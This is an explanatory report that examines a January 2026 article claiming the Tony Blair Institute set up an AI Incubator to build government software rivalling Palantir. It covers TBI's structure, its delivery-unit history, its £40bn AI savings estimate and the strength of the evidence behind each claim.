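# The Tony Blair Institute's plan to build AI tools for governments and rival Palantir

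## What are the Tony Blair Institute and Palantir?

The Tony Blair Institute for Global Change (TBI) is a not-for-profit company in London that publishes policy papers and advises governments. Tony Blair, the British prime minister from 1997 to 2007, founded it in 2016. Palantir is an American company whose software combines and analyses data for governments, armed forces and businesses. In January 2026, Geoghegan, Bulman and Ramalho da Silva reported in *Blair bids to build own AI tools to rival Palantir* that TBI had set up an in-house team, the AI Incubator, to develop AI tools for sale to governments. The newsletter Democracy for Sale published the article, working with the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports. It cited unnamed current and former TBI staff, some of whom described the plan as a bid to rival Palantir.

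### The institute

Blair registered TBI on 1 December 2016, and Companies House, the official register of British companies, has listed him as a director since that day. TBI was largely a merger of organisations he already ran. According to the Tony Blair Institute's *Financial statements for the year ending 31 December 2017* (2018), it took over staff and activities from the Africa Governance Initiative, which advised African governments; the Tony Blair Faith Foundation; and his business Windrush Ventures. The Tony Blair Institute (2016) announced at its founding that he was also giving it Windrush's reserves, about £8m, as seed money.

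TBI is legally a company limited by guarantee. Such a company normally has members, who each promise a small fixed sum towards its debts if it fails, instead of shareholders, who own the company and can take its profits as dividends. Blair is TBI's only member, described as the "sole owner" in its early accounts and, more exactly, as the "sole subscribing member" in its latest ones. The members of a British company can vote out its directors, so TBI's board ultimately answers to him. Blair is also executive chairman, and the articles of association, the company's rulebook, bar him from drawing a salary.

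TBI's not-for-profit status does not prevent it from selling software. It may charge for its services, compete with commercial firms and pay high salaries, but it has undertaken to put any surplus back into its work. In 2018 it took in $45.2m and had a surplus of $3.5m, which it reinvested, according to the Tony Blair Institute's *Financial statements for the year ending 31 December 2018* (2019). Its best-paid employee earned $1.26m in 2023, according to *Inside the Tony Blair Institute* (Geoghegan and Bulman, 2025). Its customers include companies as well as governments. In September 2026 Amin and Geoghegan, in *Tony Blair Institute’s $25,000 corporate network “smells like cash for access”*, reported from internal documents that TBI charges companies $25,000 a year or more to belong to a corporate network.

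TBI does two kinds of work, one of which is publishing policy papers. In these it argues for particular reforms, many of them in Britain and many involving technology. A paper from early 2025, for example, set out how to build a national library of government data. In October 2026 TBI was featuring papers on energy prices, prediction markets and how Latin American governments should regulate AI. Most people would call this the work of a think tank, but TBI said in its 2018 accounts that its policy arm was not a think tank and that it preferred the term "non-partisan policy platform".

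The other kind of work is advice, which takes up far more of the organisation. TBI places teams inside governments, often in or near the office of the president or prime minister, to help plan and carry out reforms. The advice can be surprisingly basic. In *The art of delivery*, Hymowitz (2016) recalled a meeting in Liberia at which Blair was working out whether his new Africa initiative could help President Ellen Johnson Sirleaf. Hymowitz, who then worked for the Liberian presidency and later joined Blair's organisation, had expected to discuss roads and jobs, but Blair talked about the president's diary. He reasoned that if she spent her time on her priorities, her ministers would feel the pressure and get the support.

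TBI's policy papers and its staff placements in government sometimes overlap. Geoghegan and Bulman found that a TBI employee, Tom Westgarth, had joined the small team working on the British government's AI Opportunities Action Plan while TBI kept paying his salary.

The Tony Blair Institute (TBI) employed an average of 786 people in 2024, according to its *Financial Statements and Reports for the Year Ending 31 December 2024* (2025). It had a presence in more than 40 countries at the end of that year and was running 122 active projects. Six years earlier, its average staff count was 213. Other sources give larger numbers. Geoghegan and Bulman, for example, reported "more than 900 staff" in at least 45 countries. Both staff counts may be accurate, since a yearly average trails the headcount of a growing organisation. The accounts are the firmest source because only their figures come with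 a stated date and method, but they predate a round of redundancies in late 2025.

### The delivery unit

Much of what TBI's advisers offer goes back to an office that Blair created in 2001. Two years after his landslide victory of 1997, he complained publicly of the "scars on my back" from trying to reform public services. Spending had begun to rise steeply, so money was no longer the main obstacle. *The Art of Delivery* (Clement, 2022) describes how Blair, after winning a second election, asked Michael Barber to set up the Prime Minister's Delivery Unit. Barber was a former teacher and professor of education who had run Blair's school reforms. A delivery unit is a small team at the centre of a government that tracks progress on the leader's priorities and steps in where it stalls.

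Barber's method required Blair to choose a short list of priorities, in health, education, transport, crime and asylum, and stick to it. Barber kept the unit to about 40 staff because he did not want one bureaucracy supervising a larger one. The unit collected figures from the departments and compared them with the targets. According to Devpolicy's *Pulling the lever* (2014), it used a traffic-light system to show which ministries were on course. Every two to three months, Blair held a stocktake for each policy area, where he reviewed the state of each target with the responsible minister, the department's top official, the Treasury and Barber's team.

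The stocktakes made the charts effective because a minister finds it much harder to ignore a red light on a page when the prime minister is holding it than when it comes only from the 40 officials who drew it up. Clement adds that the unit constantly depended on relationships, including with the Treasury under Blair's rival Gordon Brown, and that Barber spent much of his effort maintaining them.

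In *How Keir Starmer's government can be built for delivery*, written in 2025 for the Institute for Government, a London think tank, Conway and Howes said that many still see the unit as the "gold standard", and they credited it with meeting targets in all four of the areas it covered. Clement reported more mixed results, even though she was writing for the government's own history blog while holding a research post at 10 Downing Street. By the summer of 2005 the government had hit its main targets for emergency-department waits, family-doctor appointments and punctual trains, but had missed those for literacy, numeracy and road congestion. Most things the unit tracked did improve, but a great deal of new money was arriving at the same time, so it is hard to say how much of the gain was due to the 40-person unit. Critics at the time also thought that the targets made policy rigid and concentrated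 it at the top.

David Cameron's government scrapped the unit in 2010 and soon built a replacement with many of the same staff and tools. Oliver Letwin, the minister who had decided to abolish the unit, later called the decision a "terrible mistake".

By then Blair had taken the idea to Africa. In the Center for Global Development's *How Making Government Work Can Transform Africa*, he argued that good government must be able to get things done as well as be free of corruption, and that outsiders had neglected this capacity. His Africa Governance Initiative started work in 2008 and helped governments set up their own delivery units. By the Tony Blair Institute's own count in *Deliver Better* (2021), no African president or prime minister had such a unit in 2008, and half of the continent's governments had one by 2021. *Deliver Better* does not separate the units that TBI helped to build from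 the rest. Kenya's unit coordinated a programme on food, housing, manufacturing and health care. Senegal's brought officials and outside groups together to plan how the country could make half of its own medicines by 2035.

The number of units is a poor measure of results. Global Government Forum's *Rush of new delivery units enjoying mixed success, says think tank* (2017) covered a study by Jen Gold of the Institute for Government, who found delivery units at the centre of government in 25 countries. Some had done well. In Malaysia, for example, street crime fell by a third in the year after a unit took it on. But eight units had closed since 2014, and others were "limping on" without political backing. The World Bank's *Four ways delivery units in Africa can drive change* also noted that the model had problems where governments copied it without regard to local circumstances.

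Hymowitz conceded that Blair's Africa Governance Initiative had probably relied too much on delivery units in its early years. He said that in one country the unit's staff did not feel able to challenge ministers because the president had not fully backed them. They kept monitoring, but it had no effect.

This history matters because TBI's AI Incubator is reportedly developing a "delivery dashboard", which would use AI to advise political leaders on their decisions. Geoghegan and colleagues attribute this description to a former employee. TBI was already recommending in 2021 that governments build data technology into their delivery work. Part of a delivery unit's work is gathering figures, checking them against targets and flagging what has slipped, and software might well do that faster than 40 officials. The rest requires a leader to use political capital to act on the findings, and the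 Liberian diary and the toothless unit both suggest that delivery tends to fail at this stage.

### Palantir, Oracle and language models

Peter Thiel, a co-founder of the payments company PayPal, conceived Palantir after the attacks of 11 September 2001. He wanted to apply PayPal's fraud detection technology to government data to find terrorists. According to Prospect's *How Palantir infiltrated the state* (2025), Thiel recruited Alex Karp, an old classmate from Stanford, to run the company in 2004, and the CIA's venture capital arm was an early investor. Palantir sells software that links an organisation's scattered records so that staff can search and analyse them, and it sends its own engineers to work alongside the customer. Its British clients include the Ministry of Defence, the police and the National Health Service (NHS), where it leads a consortium building a platform to connect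 hospital data. Some opponents in Britain object to the company's other work. Its software has reportedly helped American immigration agents with deportations, and it has agreed to support Israel's war effort. Campaigners also object to a private firm with that history handling patient records. Palantir and the NHS answer that the contract gives the company no rights over the data. Louis Mosley, who runs Palantir's British business, told MPs in 2025 that the company serves elected governments and does not pick and choose among their policies.

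Larry Ellison is the American billionaire who founded Oracle, a database and cloud-computing company that also sells a great deal to the British state. His personal foundation has given or pledged at least £257m to TBI since 2021, according to Geoghegan and Bulman.

The tools that TBI wants to sell would be built on large language models, which are AI systems that have learned from a huge amount of text how to continue whatever text a user supplies. During training, a program repeatedly predicts the next fragment of a passage, compares its prediction with the real one and adjusts billions of internal numbers to make the next prediction slightly better. Further training teaches the model to follow instructions, so it can answer questions, summarise documents and write drafts. It cannot see a ministry's private files unless someone provides them, and it sometimes gives false answers as confidently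 as true ones.

An application is a product built on top of a model. The builder usually pays the model's maker for access and adds a screen to work from, a connection to the customer's records, limits on who may see what, and standing instructions for the task. Suppose a minister wants to know which hospital projects are running late. The application finds the latest progress reports, passes them to the model with the question, and displays the reply. The minister doesn't need to know whose model produced it, and the builder could later swap that model for another.

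Everyday names blur the difference between AI models and applications. ChatGPT is OpenAI's application for chatting with its own models. Claude is the name of both a family of models and the application through which people use them. TBI's AI Incubator would make only applications. Sources told Geoghegan and colleagues that it would build on existing language models and would not offer a competitor to ChatGPT or Claude. Only very rich companies and states can pay for the computing power needed to train a leading model from scratch. An application costs far less to build, so an organisation of 786 people can consider making one.

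## What did Democracy for Sale report, and how well is it supported?

Geoghegan and colleagues reported that TBI was spending heavily on its AI tools while cutting staff elsewhere. Their article came out on 8 January 2026, according to the source list of *The Uncle Larry Doctrine*, a commentary written a few days later for the newsletter The Drey Dossier.

According to the article, TBI launched its AI Incubator in spring 2025. Its leaders are Benedict Macon-Cooney, a former speechwriter, and Laura Gilbert, a particle physicist who ran data science at 10 Downing Street and created the Incubator for AI (i.AI), the British government's own AI product team. The article calls both teams an "AI Incubator", so a quick reader could easily mistake them for one.

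Most of the other claims came from current and former TBI staff. They told the reporters that the tools would help political leaders make decisions, and that TBI particularly wanted authoritarian Gulf states as customers. Senior leaders reportedly hoped that the team would turn the whole organisation into a technology company. Sources said that Ellison was going to pay for the work but changed his mind. One former employee said that the products existed only on PowerPoint slides.

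### The sources

In the year before publication, Democracy for Sale and Lighthouse Reports spoke to "dozens of current and former staff" as part of a wider investigation of how big technology companies influence governments. An earlier article from the same investigation, which the New Statesman and the Brazilian outlet Agência Pública published in different versions, drew on interviews with 29 current and former staff and dealt largely with Ellison's money. Some of the "dozens" are presumably the same people. Geoghegan and colleagues don't say how many talked about TBI's AI Incubator, only that "multiple sources" confirmed its existence.

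Democracy for Sale quotes unnamed insiders at some length six times. Five of the quotations come from former employees and the sixth from "one source", so none clearly comes from anyone who still worked at TBI. The speakers aren't given labels such as "employee A", so the quotations could come from anywhere between two and six people.

The only people who commented under their own names were outsiders. Rachel Coldicutt, who runs the research company Careful Industries, said that building tools is much harder than selling advice and pays less unless done at scale. Beeban Kidron, a member of the House of Lords who had already criticised TBI's proposals on AI and copyright, objected to "black-box technologies" making political decisions. Neither claimed inside knowledge of TBI, and their opinions about the plan add no evidence that it exists.

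TBI knew every point in the article before publication and declined to comment. It could have corrected any mistakes, so its silence slightly supports the article, but only slightly, because organisations also refuse to comment on false stories.

### "Rival Palantir" and "insane"

The headline, "Blair bids to build own AI tools to rival Palantir", presents the rivalry as Blair's own aim. In the more careful text beneath it, "insiders" describe the plan as a bid to "rival Palantir", and some of them worry that TBI wants to become the "new Palantir".

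The most specific evidence is one person's recollection that "some senior staff used the Palantir comparison often" and were "obsessed" with the idea that they could rival technology companies. If that is right, critics did not invent the comparison. But this is a second-hand account of office talk, with no names or dates, and it is unclear what the staff meant. They may have wanted to bid against Palantir for contracts, admired the way it places its engineers alongside customers, or just been trying to impress a meeting.

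TBI does not appear ever to have stated publicly that it wants to rival Palantir. In a job advert that Geoghegan and colleagues quoted, TBI said the team's mission was to "reinvent government leadership and revolutionise public services", which is ambitious but does not mention Palantir.

The article's subheading attributes the word "insane" to "TBI insiders", and the text refers to "some" who thought it insane for a non-profit to compete with major technology companies. But the article quotes only one person, a former employee, using the word. That person asked what would stop OpenAI or another company from doing the same thing, and why TBI didn't form a partnership with the technology companies instead. The former employee also complained of a "weird obsession" with building and owning the tools so that TBI could license them to others.

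This speaker was talking about OpenAI. The quoted objection is that large AI companies could make these tools themselves. Anyone who reads only the headline and subheading will probably conclude instead that insiders thought it insane to take on Palantir in particular.

### How strong is the evidence for each claim?

The team certainly exists, and TBI never hid it. TBI's job advert for the AI Incubator, *Principal Applied AI Engineer*, asked for people who had worked in both industry and government. Gilbert described the project in *From Particle Physics to Parliament*, an interview for the podcast Digitally Curious. The host's website, Actionable Futurist (2025), dates the interview to August 2025, five months before the article. She said that TBI's work was "taking on a more practical tone" and that it was hiring AI and data experts "to actually deliver products and solutions" for governments.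 She also said that the team was "wrapping" large language models, which means building applications on top of them. In an undated interview with the recruitment company Harvey Nash, she said that her engineers were "directly building AI solutions to help leaders govern better".

Gilbert's public statements support much of the story. One former staff member told Geoghegan and colleagues that TBI used to work more like a consultancy and now wanted to be "more of a provider of the technology". Gilbert had said much the same in public, in friendlier terms. The article added claims about the scale of the ambition, the trouble over money and the lack of finished products, but the evidence for these is thinner.

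The launch date also fits what is known of Gilbert's career. She left Downing Street in January 2025, according to the Ellison Institute of Technology's *Dr Laura Gilbert*. Geoghegan and colleagues reported that she spent four months at the institute, which is funded by Ellison, before joining TBI, so she would have arrived there in about May at the earliest.

TBI's accounts also document the loss, which was $4.3m (£3.2m) in 2024. The AI Incubator did not exist until 2025, so it could hardly have caused that loss. Geoghegan and colleagues did not claim that it had, though they mentioned the loss next to the new spending. *The Uncle Larry Doctrine* went further, saying that TBI had made the loss "while pouring money into this pivot". Democracy for Sale's article does not give the AI Incubator's cost. The closest it comes is reporting that the incubator's top earners make up to £370,000.

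The former employee's account of licensing partly conflicts with the public record. Harvey Nash's summary of the Gilbert interview mentions a Promethean Project, through which TBI wants governments and industry to build open AI tools together. Schenker, in *Interview Of The Week*, also described an initiative of Gilbert's for open-source tools, whose code anyone may inspect and reuse. The former employee may still be right, since TBI could give some tools away and charge for others. But the claim that TBI wanted to own what it built comes from one person, and it can't be the whole of TBI's policy.

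The table sorts the main claims by the best evidence for each.

| Claim | Best evidence |
|---|---|
| TBI has a team called the AI Incubator | Document: job adverts |
| The team was hiring engineers | Document: job adverts |
| TBI made a loss in 2024 | Document: annual accounts |
| The team is building products for governments | Named person: Gilbert |
| The products run on existing language models | Named person: Gilbert |
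| TBI's leaders hope to turn it into a technology company | Unnamed sources, apparently several |
| TBI plans to sell the tools, particularly to Gulf states | Several unnamed sources |
| The plan is a bid to rival Palantir | Several unnamed sources |
| Ellison was going to fund the team but decided not to | Several unnamed sources |
| Senior staff often compared TBI with Palantir | One unnamed source |
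| TBI wants to own the tools and license them | One unnamed former employee |
| The products existed only on slides | One unnamed former employee |
| The move into technology was the main reason for the 2025 layoffs | One unnamed former employee |
| Blair sees the team as his legacy | One unnamed former employee |
| The team's top earners make up to £370,000 | No source given |

Geoghegan and colleagues cite several sources but do not explain how they knew about the sales plans or Ellison's decision. If they all heard the same rumour, they amount to one piece of evidence. Ellison's institute's page on Gilbert describes a joint programme with TBI to supply governments with "AI solutions". This makes the claim about Ellison more plausible, but it does not show that he promised money for the AI Incubator or withdrew it.

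### What former staff could know

Former employees are good witnesses to what managers told them, what the slides showed and why TBI said it was letting people go. TBI laid off dozens of staff towards the end of 2025, so some of the sources may have left only weeks before the article came out. Others may have left much earlier. The *New Statesman* version of the 2025 investigation mentions interviewees who had left "in recent years" because of Ellison's influence. Anyone who left before the spring of 2025 never worked alongside the AI Incubator and could know of it only from early plans or from friends who stayed.

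The remark that the products "don't exist yet" is decent evidence about TBI in 2025 but not about TBI now, because claims about progress go out of date fastest. A tool that was only a slide when someone left in the autumn might have been a working prototype by January.

A source's job also matters, because few employees see the payroll or hear what a donor has decided. Nobody can directly observe that Blair regards a project as his legacy, although a colleague might have heard him say so. People who lost their jobs while TBI was hiring AI engineers had reason to resent the new team, and contented staff had less reason to talk to reporters. Resentful sources may still be right, but their account needs more support than a neutral person's would, particularly on why TBI cut the jobs.

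### The outlet's outlook

Democracy for Sale campaigns as well as reports. The article ends with an appeal to readers to "join the fight to protect democracy" by subscribing from £5 a month, and lists "critical legal challenges" among the work this pays for. The Lead's *The Palantir manifesto and why you should care* describes one of these, a challenge to the government concerning Palantir that Democracy for Sale is backing with the Good Law Project, a campaign group that brings court cases. Many of the newsletter's subscribers presumably dislike Palantir already, so they would read "the new Palantir" as an accusation. That would give an editor good reason to put the comparison in the headline, ahead of duller but better-supported facts about a software team.

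The body of the article is fairer than this might suggest. Geoghegan and colleagues put their points to TBI before publication and generally marked which claims came from insiders. They also included facts that make TBI look less formidable, such as its unfinished products, and gave the case for the plan, that TBI knows more than the technology giants about how government works. The outlet's views seem to have affected the choice and framing of the story more than the individual facts.

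### Has anyone confirmed it, or has TBI replied?

No other newsroom appears to have independently confirmed TBI's ambition to rival Palantir. Lighthouse Reports worked on the original article, so it isn't a second source. *The Uncle Larry Doctrine* relies on the article and adds a theory that Ellison is using TBI to compete with Palantir on Oracle's behalf. It gives no evidence for this, and describes TBI as "funded entirely by Larry Ellison" without mentioning that the article's sources said he had declined to fund the AI Incubator. openDemocracy's *Top civil servant boomeranged between government and Tony Blair Institute* is original reporting, but it is about TBI staff working inside the British government.

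The general turn towards AI has better support. InfluenceWatch's *Tony Blair Institute for Global Change* notes that the Financial Times reported a restructuring at TBI in October 2025, three months before the Democracy for Sale article. In a statement that POLITICO obtained in May 2026, TBI said it was reviewing its organisation and changing its "operating model as we focus on governing in the age of AI". TBI was responding to a report that it would cut staff as it moved towards AI. The blog Viral Showbiz Pinay reposted the statement in *Tony Blair’s consultancy doubles down on AI and restructures in Europe* (2026). The statement makes the former employee's claim that the same shift caused the 2025 layoffs more believable, although it concerns a later round of changes. It doesn't mention Palantir or any plan to sell software.

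TBI does not appear to have answered the January article, but Gilbert has continued to argue for the kind of work her team does. In *How AI can transform policymaking*, Gilbert (2026) recalled watching "four blokes from the same school" produce a policy overnight in Downing Street, over pizza and beer, for announcement the next morning. She argued that such policies fail because nobody asks the questions that would expose their flaws. Her complaint that politicians often don't think their policies through partly answers Kidron, who expects them to do so. It has no bearing on whether TBI's managers set out to build a new Palantir.

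## Why is the institute moving from advice to software?

Gilbert's complaint about policymaking in Downing Street is part of a larger argument TBI has made since at least 2024, that Britain's 20th-century model of government no longer works and leaders should rebuild it around AI. TBI calls the result the "Reimagined State". Former staff give less idealistic reasons for the move into software. They say Blair wanted a legacy, and TBI wanted something it could own and license and did not want to miss the AI boom.

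### The Reimagined State

In May 2024, shortly before a general election, TBI set out the argument at length in *Governing in the Age of AI* (Macon-Cooney, Kakkad and colleagues, 2024), a paper written with Faculty, a British company that builds AI systems. The paper starts from a problem economists call Baumol's cost disease. As some industries become more productive, wages rise across the economy. Hospitals and schools then have to pay more too, but a nurse cannot see many more patients in an hour than before. Public services therefore cost more each year without getting better.

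Governments cover the bill by putting off investment and holding down pay. Good staff then leave, backlogs grow, and those who remain spend their days on emergencies. Macon-Cooney and colleagues called this the "doom loop". They thought the usual remedies, spending more or offering less, had nearly reached their limits. They also thought AI could break the loop by letting the same staff do more.

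They then described what Britain might look like in 2030. Every citizen would have a digital assistant that found the services they qualified for, officials would work alongside AI "co-workers", and ministers would test policies on a "National Policy Twin", a tool combining government data and regulations. An "AI Mission Control" in Downing Street would drive the change, and its head would report to the prime minister. Mission Control closely resembles the delivery unit that Barber ran for Blair.

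The Tony Blair Institute (TBI) also makes a political argument. *The Reimagined State*, its web page collecting this work, says that voters are abandoning centrist parties because they no longer trust them to bring about meaningful change. Blair himself wants a state that is "smaller, more strategic and providing greater efficiency at lower cost", according to the Inverness Courier's *Government must be ‘reordered’ around AI, says Tony Blair*.

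Gilbert is more concerned with bad decisions than with cost. Her main example is a £3.7bn reform of probation, the supervision of offenders outside prison, which the Ministry of Justice launched in 2014. The ministry handed low- and medium-risk cases to private companies and paid them by results. But figures on reoffending take two years to arrive, and nobody can trace them to a particular company, so the ministry could not properly measure the results it was paying for. It had forecast £10.4bn in economic benefits. Instead, the number of new offences per reoffender rose by 22%, and ending the contracts early cost another £467m.

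Gilbert blames failures like this on nobody asking the right questions. Her example doesn't quite fit, because she also says that probation staff objected and that a committee of MPs warned in 2016 that the payment model could not work. The government received these objections but carried on. With software, a minister might have seen them sooner, but could still have ignored them.

### How the 2024 paper reached £40 billion

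The best-known number in the 2024 paper is a gain of £40bn a year for the British public sector. The calculation has four steps:

1. **The share of work that AI could do.** The National Audit Office, which checks government spending for Parliament, had cited an internal analysis by a government digital team, the Central Digital and Data Office. It put the share at about a third of tasks.
2. **The value of that work.** Public-sector staff outside local government cost £176.2bn in 2022–23. A third of that is roughly £58bn a year.
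3. **Time for adoption.** Macon-Cooney and colleagues phased the gains in between 2025 and 2029 and adjusted for inflation. This gave £199.7bn over five years, compared with £290bn if the full £58bn had arrived every year.
4. **The yearly average.** Dividing £199.7bn by five gives about £40bn.

The paper put the costs at £9.2bn over the five years, about half for computing power and the rest for linking up data, building the tools and hiring people. It described the £40bn as the gain after costs, but that is the gain before costs. The gain after costs would be about £38bn.

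That slip hardly affects the estimate, and neither does the difficulty of estimating the costs. If the costs were five times higher, the five-year gain would still be more than £150bn. The estimate depends almost entirely on the "third" in the first step, which Macon-Cooney and colleagues worded in three ways. In their summary, AI could *improve* "up to a third" of public-sector tasks. Later, it could *replace* "at least a third" of *routine* tasks in government, and in the costing chapter it could *automate* "approximately a third" of tasks.

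The £58bn figure is right only if AI fully replaces staff on a third of all paid work. If AI only halved the time staff spent on those tasks, the figure would be £29bn. The pay bill also includes nurses and soldiers, much of whose work is physical. The Institute for Public Policy Research, a London think tank, put the potential benefit of generative AI in public-sector jobs at £24bn a year, in an estimate quoted in the same paper.

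Saving time also doesn't necessarily save money. In the costing chapter, the £40bn is a productivity gain, but in the foreword Blair and Marc Warner, Faculty's chief executive, wrote that it could be "saved". If AI frees an hour of a civil servant's day, the Treasury saves nothing unless the government employs fewer people. The public may still benefit from better service, but that does not reduce government debt.

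Some of the smaller estimates take one good result and assume it would hold everywhere. Analysts at the research company Verian, for instance, used AI to get through 20 interview transcripts a day instead of three. Macon-Cooney and colleagues applied the same speed-up to the roughly 750 public consultations the government runs each year and estimated a saving of up to £65.8m.

They also estimated that better sorting of cases could clear the backlog of new claims for Personal Independence Payment, a disability benefit, in ten months for less than £100,000. That price covers only the fee for running a language model on each application, about 10p a time. It leaves out the cost of building the system and checking that it sorts claims fairly.

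### What the critics said

Critics targeted a follow-up paper that Blair presented in July 2024, just after Labour won the election. In it, TBI predicted that AI could partly automate more than 40% of public-sector workers' tasks and save a fifth of their time. Critics appear to have left the £40bn figure largely unchallenged.

To find out which work tasks AI could speed up, TBI started with an American database of about 20,000 tasks. It decided that asking human experts about each one would be impractical, so it used GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading language model, to assess them. 404 Media covered the study under the headline *AI Finds That AI Is Great In New Garbage Research*. Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, compared the method to consulting a Magic 8 ball, a toy that gives random answers. According to *Tony Blair Institute comes under scrutiny for AI study*, Mohammad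 Amir Anwar of Oxford University said that TBI was "making shit up".

The blog post *Credible Estimates and Open Science* made a more useful criticism. OpenAI researchers had already done a similar exercise with both GPT-4 and human raters. TBI set that work aside, partly on the grounds that language models are "mysterious" and do not always give the same answer, but then used one itself.

TBI objected to the coverage. *The Tony Blair Insitute did not simply ask ChatGPT for the results* (2024) reported a spokesperson as saying that TBI had built its approach on "previous academic papers and empirical research". That is a fair answer to the jokes, since TBI had a procedure and described it openly, but it does not show that GPT-4's judgements were right. Showing that would require comparing them with expert ratings or, better, with timed trials of people doing the work.

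A later study offers some evidence for the broad picture. *Report Finds Generative AI Could Support 41% of Public Sector Work* (Werner, 2025) describes research by the Alan Turing Institute, the Office for National Statistics and the Department for Transport, which used a survey of how public-sector workers spend their time and found that generative AI could support about 41% of it. "Support" could mean anything from drafting a whole report to tidying up an email, so the 41% is not an estimate of time saved.

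The July paper also casts doubt on the May paper's estimate of savings. A fifth of the £176.2bn pay bill is about £35bn a year, well below the £58bn that TBI reached in May by counting a third of tasks as fully automated. Language models have improved a lot since GPT-4, so they can presumably do a larger share of the work now than either paper assumed. The savings still depend on what governments do with the time saved.

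### From policy paper to product team

The 2024 paper was already close to a business plan for a company selling AI applications to government. Macon-Cooney and colleagues thought that the government should train very few models of its own and that most of the work would be building applications on top of existing models. The government would need thousands of these applications, each costing a few million pounds or less. They expected departments to build some themselves and to work with private AI companies on most of the rest.

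About a year later, in spring 2025, TBI launched its AI Incubator under Gilbert and Macon-Cooney to make applications of this kind. Macon-Cooney is listed first among the paper's contributors.

The former employee who blamed the job cuts of late 2025 mainly on this shift may be right, though TBI had just reported a loss and might have made them anyway. According to Geoghegan and colleagues, critics inside TBI were unhappy with the leadership of its chief executive, Catherine Rimmer, and also pointed to significant new spending on projects based in Britain, especially in technology. If they were right about the spending, TBI was moving money around as well as saving it. The cuts did not turn TBI into a software company, since even a hundred redundancies would have left most of the organisation in place.

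On 16 January 2026, eight days after Democracy for Sale's article, the Tony Blair Institute (2026) announced a paper, *Public-Service Reform in the Age of AI*, in which it argued that Britain's model of government was "no longer capable of delivering". David Blunkett and John Reid, who had both served in Blair's cabinet, wrote the foreword, complaining that the government had no shared theory of reform.

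A second reorganisation followed in May. The POLITICO article that Viral Showbiz Pinay reposted also described plans to open a centre for "leading in the age of AI" in the autumn. TBI wanted to become governments' leading partner in the global AI race. The changes would also affect the Brussels office it had opened in 2023. TBI planned to keep a presence there to support Andreea Zugravu, its new managing director for Europe and a former partner at the consulting firm McKinsey.

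It is not clear whether the centre has opened, or whether the AI Incubator is part of it. The Tony Blair Institute's publications page, *Shaping policy & debate*, lists a paper called *Leading in the Age of AI*, but the "centre" in the paper's description is the centre of government, which TBI wants to strengthen so that it can drive technological change. The shared name suggests that the new centre will promote the same ideas, but does not show whether it will sell software.

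By September 2026 Blair was applying the argument to intelligence operations. *AI must be at heart of intelligence operations, says Tony Blair* (Harding, 2026) reported his warning that politicians must adapt to AI or suffer "profound and compounding disadvantage". He also said governments should use AI to help with policy decisions. A day later, *Tony Blair warns leaders to resist growing AI 'techlash'* (Koopman, 2026) reported his view that countries could end up poorer if they gave in to public hostility to AI and slowed down.

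TBI had already shown an interest in intelligence in 2024, when it proposed that Britain train its own language model for national security, "CrownIntel", at a cost of about £70m over five years. Palantir also started in intelligence, which makes the two organisations easy to compare. But Blair was urging governments to use AI in this work, not offering to supply it.

### Legacy, ownership and the AI boom

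Blair seems to believe what TBI says about AI. Geoghegan and colleagues reported that in a private meeting after the 2024 election, he told Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, that there was "no other solution to productivity, no other route to growth". He made much the same case in public.

That belief explains why TBI would urge governments to use AI, but not why TBI should build the software. It could have kept advising governments and left the applications to companies like Faculty, as the 2024 paper largely recommended. Supporters of the change say TBI understands government better than technology companies do. This is a reason for TBI to be involved, but it could have done so as a partner, as one former employee wanted.

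Insiders say that part of the motive is to own the intellectual property, meaning the legal rights to the software. One former employee thought this a "weird obsession", but it makes commercial sense. An adviser can work for only one government at a time, while TBI could sell the same program to twenty, though each would need some help installing and adapting it. A partner company would probably have kept the rights, or at least a share of the income.

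The claim about Blair's legacy also comes from a single former employee, and nobody has quoted Blair saying it. It is plausible, because governments around the world copied his delivery unit and a widely used AI tool for leaders would be a natural successor, but concern for legacy could explain almost any large project that a former prime minister took up in his seventies.

Another former staff member said that TBI wanted to get on the "AI bandwagon". TBI had been publishing detailed plans for AI in government for at least a year before it set up the team, so its interest in AI wasn't sudden, but the phrase may still be a fair description of its move from writing about AI to selling it. In the 2024 foreword, Blair and Warner told company bosses that they must invest in AI "or risk perishing". That warning is especially relevant to a consultancy, because much of what it sells is research,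 summaries and slides, which its customers can increasingly get from a language model.

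## What would the tools do, and how would they work?

Geoghegan and colleagues named two products that TBI's AI Incubator was developing in January 2026, a "delivery dashboard" and a "policy black box". Neither was finished, and TBI does not appear to have described either publicly. But its job adverts and Gilbert's interviews give a reasonable idea of what the team wanted to build. Much of it seems to be fairly standard software that searches a government's documents and has a language model answer questions using the results.

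### The dashboard and the black box

The delivery dashboard would presumably show a leader's targets and the progress towards them, like a delivery unit's charts, with a language model to explain the figures and suggest what to do. The policy black box's function is less clear. One former employee said that governments could "dump all their policies and it will crunch and come up with something", which could mean a summary, a list of policies that contradict each other or an entirely new policy. The closest idea TBI has published is the National Policy Twin in the 2024 paper by Macon-Cooney and colleagues.

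"Black box" may just be a nickname. Engineers use the term for a system whose inner workings nobody can see, and a seller would probably not advertise that to a government.

The former employee who said the products existed only on slides added that TBI was showing the idea to people but had made "very little progress". Gilbert had made the work sound further along in her August 2025 interview with Actionable Futurist. She said TBI was working with an unnamed world leader who wanted high-quality briefings and some control over how they were made. She also described a tool that asks about audience and tone before drafting a speech. For policy work, her team was considering an option that would "go nuts" and suggest impossible policies, to break officials' habit of assuming that nothing can change.

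So TBI already had at least one leader involved by then. Gilbert did not say whether that leader had a working program or was paying for it. Both accounts could be right if TBI was building a custom tool for one client while the products it hoped to sell more widely existed only as slides.

TBI does not appear to have announced, piloted or sold a finished version of either product since, but it has advertised for people to manage and sell AI products. Its advert for a *Client Engagement & Delivery Lead*, which closed in February 2026, mentions an "AI Innovation Lab" that develops products for governments. The successful candidate would help to "adapt sales approaches" to each country. Its advert for a *Director - Product Management*, which closed in April, sought someone to run a portfolio of AI products, with experience of setting prices and making business cases. Neither advert mentions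 the AI Incubator, so the lab may be the same team under a new name or a different team.

These adverts are better evidence of a commercial plan than anything in the January article. They offer less support for the claim about authoritarian Gulf states, because the February advert lists the Middle East and North Africa as one of three regions where experience would be useful, alongside Asia-Pacific and Latin America. The April advert suggests that TBI was open to using products it had not built alone, because the new director would decide whether to make each one in-house, develop it with a partner or buy it.

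### What TBI was hiring people to build

The first job adverts for the Tony Blair Institute's AI Incubator, from May 2025, were vague about products. One was for an engineer to build quick prototypes and improve them as users commented. Another was for an analyst in a "fast-response data science unit" that would help leaders with urgent questions "on matters of state". The analyst would provide what is mostly a human service, cleaning up messy data, looking for patterns and producing charts and dashboards for non-specialists, all to tight deadlines. For example, a president might ask on Monday whether a fuel subsidy reaches poor families and get an answer on Wednesday.

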